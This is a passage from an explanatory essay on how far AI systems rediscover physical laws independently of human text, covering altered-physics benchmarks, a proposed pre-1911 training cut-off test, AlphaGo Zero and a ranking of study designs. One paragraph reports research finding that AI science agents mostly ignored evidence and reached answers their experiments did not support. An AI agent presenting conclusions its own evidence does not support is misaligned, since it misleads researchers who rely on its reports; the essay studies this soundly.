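| *DiscoverPhysics*, 22 worlds, 11 models | Best model: 26.4% in one attempt, 50% in five | One or two among 11 printed examples |
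| Zhang, force = mass × velocity, 3 models | 6 of 15 attempts | Gemini brought back the ordinary law in 4 of 5 attempts |
| Zhang, Aristotle's physics, 3 models | 6 of 15 attempts | Modern ideas such as density and falling in a vacuum |
| Zhang, Decay World, 3 models | 0 of 15 attempts | Most of the 23 wrong sizes among 60 predictions |
| Free exploration, altered laws | GPT-6 Astra 16.7%, Claude Opus 5 zero | The scores don't separate these errors |

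These tests and the earlier results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the influence of text varies a great deal. The models Huang and colleagues tested all fell back on the published Beer–Lambert law but did better on some other altered laws. No single value of s, the probability that a shared cause forces the answer, therefore applies to language models in general, because s depends on the model and probably also on how familiar the law is.

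A correct answer can also come from text even when the model had good evidence available. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues (2026), who examined more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26%. *DiscoverPhysics* adds that this happened even when the final answer was right. If such an agent reports a known law of nature, its experiments may have contributed nothing to the answer.

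### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Another way to limit the influence of text is to remove everything people wrote after a certain date. Zhang reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in early 2026. Researchers would give an AI system all human knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

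Success would be impressive but only limited evidence of independent discovery. By 1911 physicists already had special relativity and the idea of spacetime. Einstein had published his principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. The system would start with the questions, concepts and data that led Einstein to general relativity, so success would mainly suggest that the last few steps were hard to avoid. An earlier cut-off, such as 1899, would make the test harder by removing special relativity and the first quantum theory.

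Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train their largest models, so a model that failed might have learned too little physics and mathematics to make any discovery.

The main practical problem is leakage of later knowledge. A scan of a 1905 book may come from a later reprint with a modern introduction, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. People can also leak the answer after training, for instance by asking the model whether gravity might be a curvature of spacetime. The choice of problem is also a hint, because the testers already know that there is a theory to find and which observations it explains.

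Researchers could check whether later text leaked into a model's training data by asking the model how much the Sun bends starlight that just grazes its edge. Treating light as fast particles under Newton's gravity gives about 0.87 seconds of arc, and Einstein got nearly the same value from his 1911 theory. General relativity gives twice as much, 1.75. A model trained only on text from before general relativity should give the smaller figure, if it gives one at all. If it answered 1.75 before deriving any new equations, its training data almost certainly included later text.

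This design has one advantage over altered physics. A clean success with old texts would show that a model could reach a law of the real world without having read it, whereas finding an altered law shows that it can follow evidence in a simulation.

### A player that learned without human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it began with random moves and improved by playing millions of games against itself. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

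Over centuries, Go players have worked out many standard corner sequences, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of them on its own, which is the kind of agreement the convergence hypotheses predict. As it improved further, though, it came to prefer variations that human experts didn't normally play. It also learned some things in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple pattern of repeated threats, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

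The human sequences were therefore partly a stage the program passed through. If DeepMind had stopped training earlier, the agreement would have looked stronger than it turned out to be. The same could happen in science, where a system might rediscover a human theory because it is a good early approximation, then replace it with a better one.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a weaker player. Resemblance to human answers is therefore an unreliable measure of quality.

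Go is only a partial analogue of nature because its rules are fixed, complete and given to the program from the start. In physics, scientists are trying to find the rules. AlphaGo Zero discovered good strategies under known laws, which is closer to engineering than to discovering the laws. It could also play as many games as its computers allowed, and the result of each was certain, whereas experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. Another difference is that a joseki is good only because it helps a player win, while the conservation of energy doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

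People influenced AlphaGo Zero even though they gave it no examples of human play. They invented Go, and they chose a network design that suits a grid. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value, so the program didn't have to learn this symmetry.

### Which designs remove the most human influence?

The table ranks the designs in this section and some from earlier ones, starting with those that leave the most human influence in place.

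| Rank | Design | What it removes | Human influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Asking several language models for hypotheses | Almost nothing | Shared text, shared training methods, the choice of papers |
| 5 | A language model with a text cut-off | Statements of the later law, if nothing leaks | Earlier theories, concepts and data, and the choice of problem |
| 4 | A language model in a world with altered physics | Any text that states the answer | Habits learned from our physics, and the design of the world |
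| 3 | A program that learns only from measurements, such as Schmidt and Lipson's | All scientific text | The variables, the apparatus and the permitted formulas |
| 2 | A network that learns only from video, such as Martini and colleagues' | All scientific text and the choice of variables | The apparatus, the camera and the design of the network |
| 1 | A learner that makes its own data without human examples, such as AlphaGo Zero | Human examples and most choices of data | The rules, the goal and the design of the network |

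The order would be different for other purposes. Altered physics ranks only in the middle because a language model still uses what it learned from text when it works in the simulated world, but it is the best design for detecting that influence, since the model's errors can be traced to their source. AlphaGo Zero ranks first although it provides no evidence about nature. Among the designs that study nature, learning from video removes the most human influence, but so far it has worked best on pendulums and other simple devices that people built and filmed.

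A stronger design would combine the top two. Researchers could take a robot that had never learned from human text and give it ordinary objects, a camera and the ability to push, drop and heat things. They would reward it for predicting what happens next in as many situations as possible, without telling it which quantities to measure. People would still have chosen the objects, the sensors and the reward. Comparing several such robots with different sensors, for example one with cameras and another with only touch and temperature sensors, would show how much those choices matter. If both robots came to track a quantity equivalent to energy, neither human text nor a shared type of sensor could explain the agreement.
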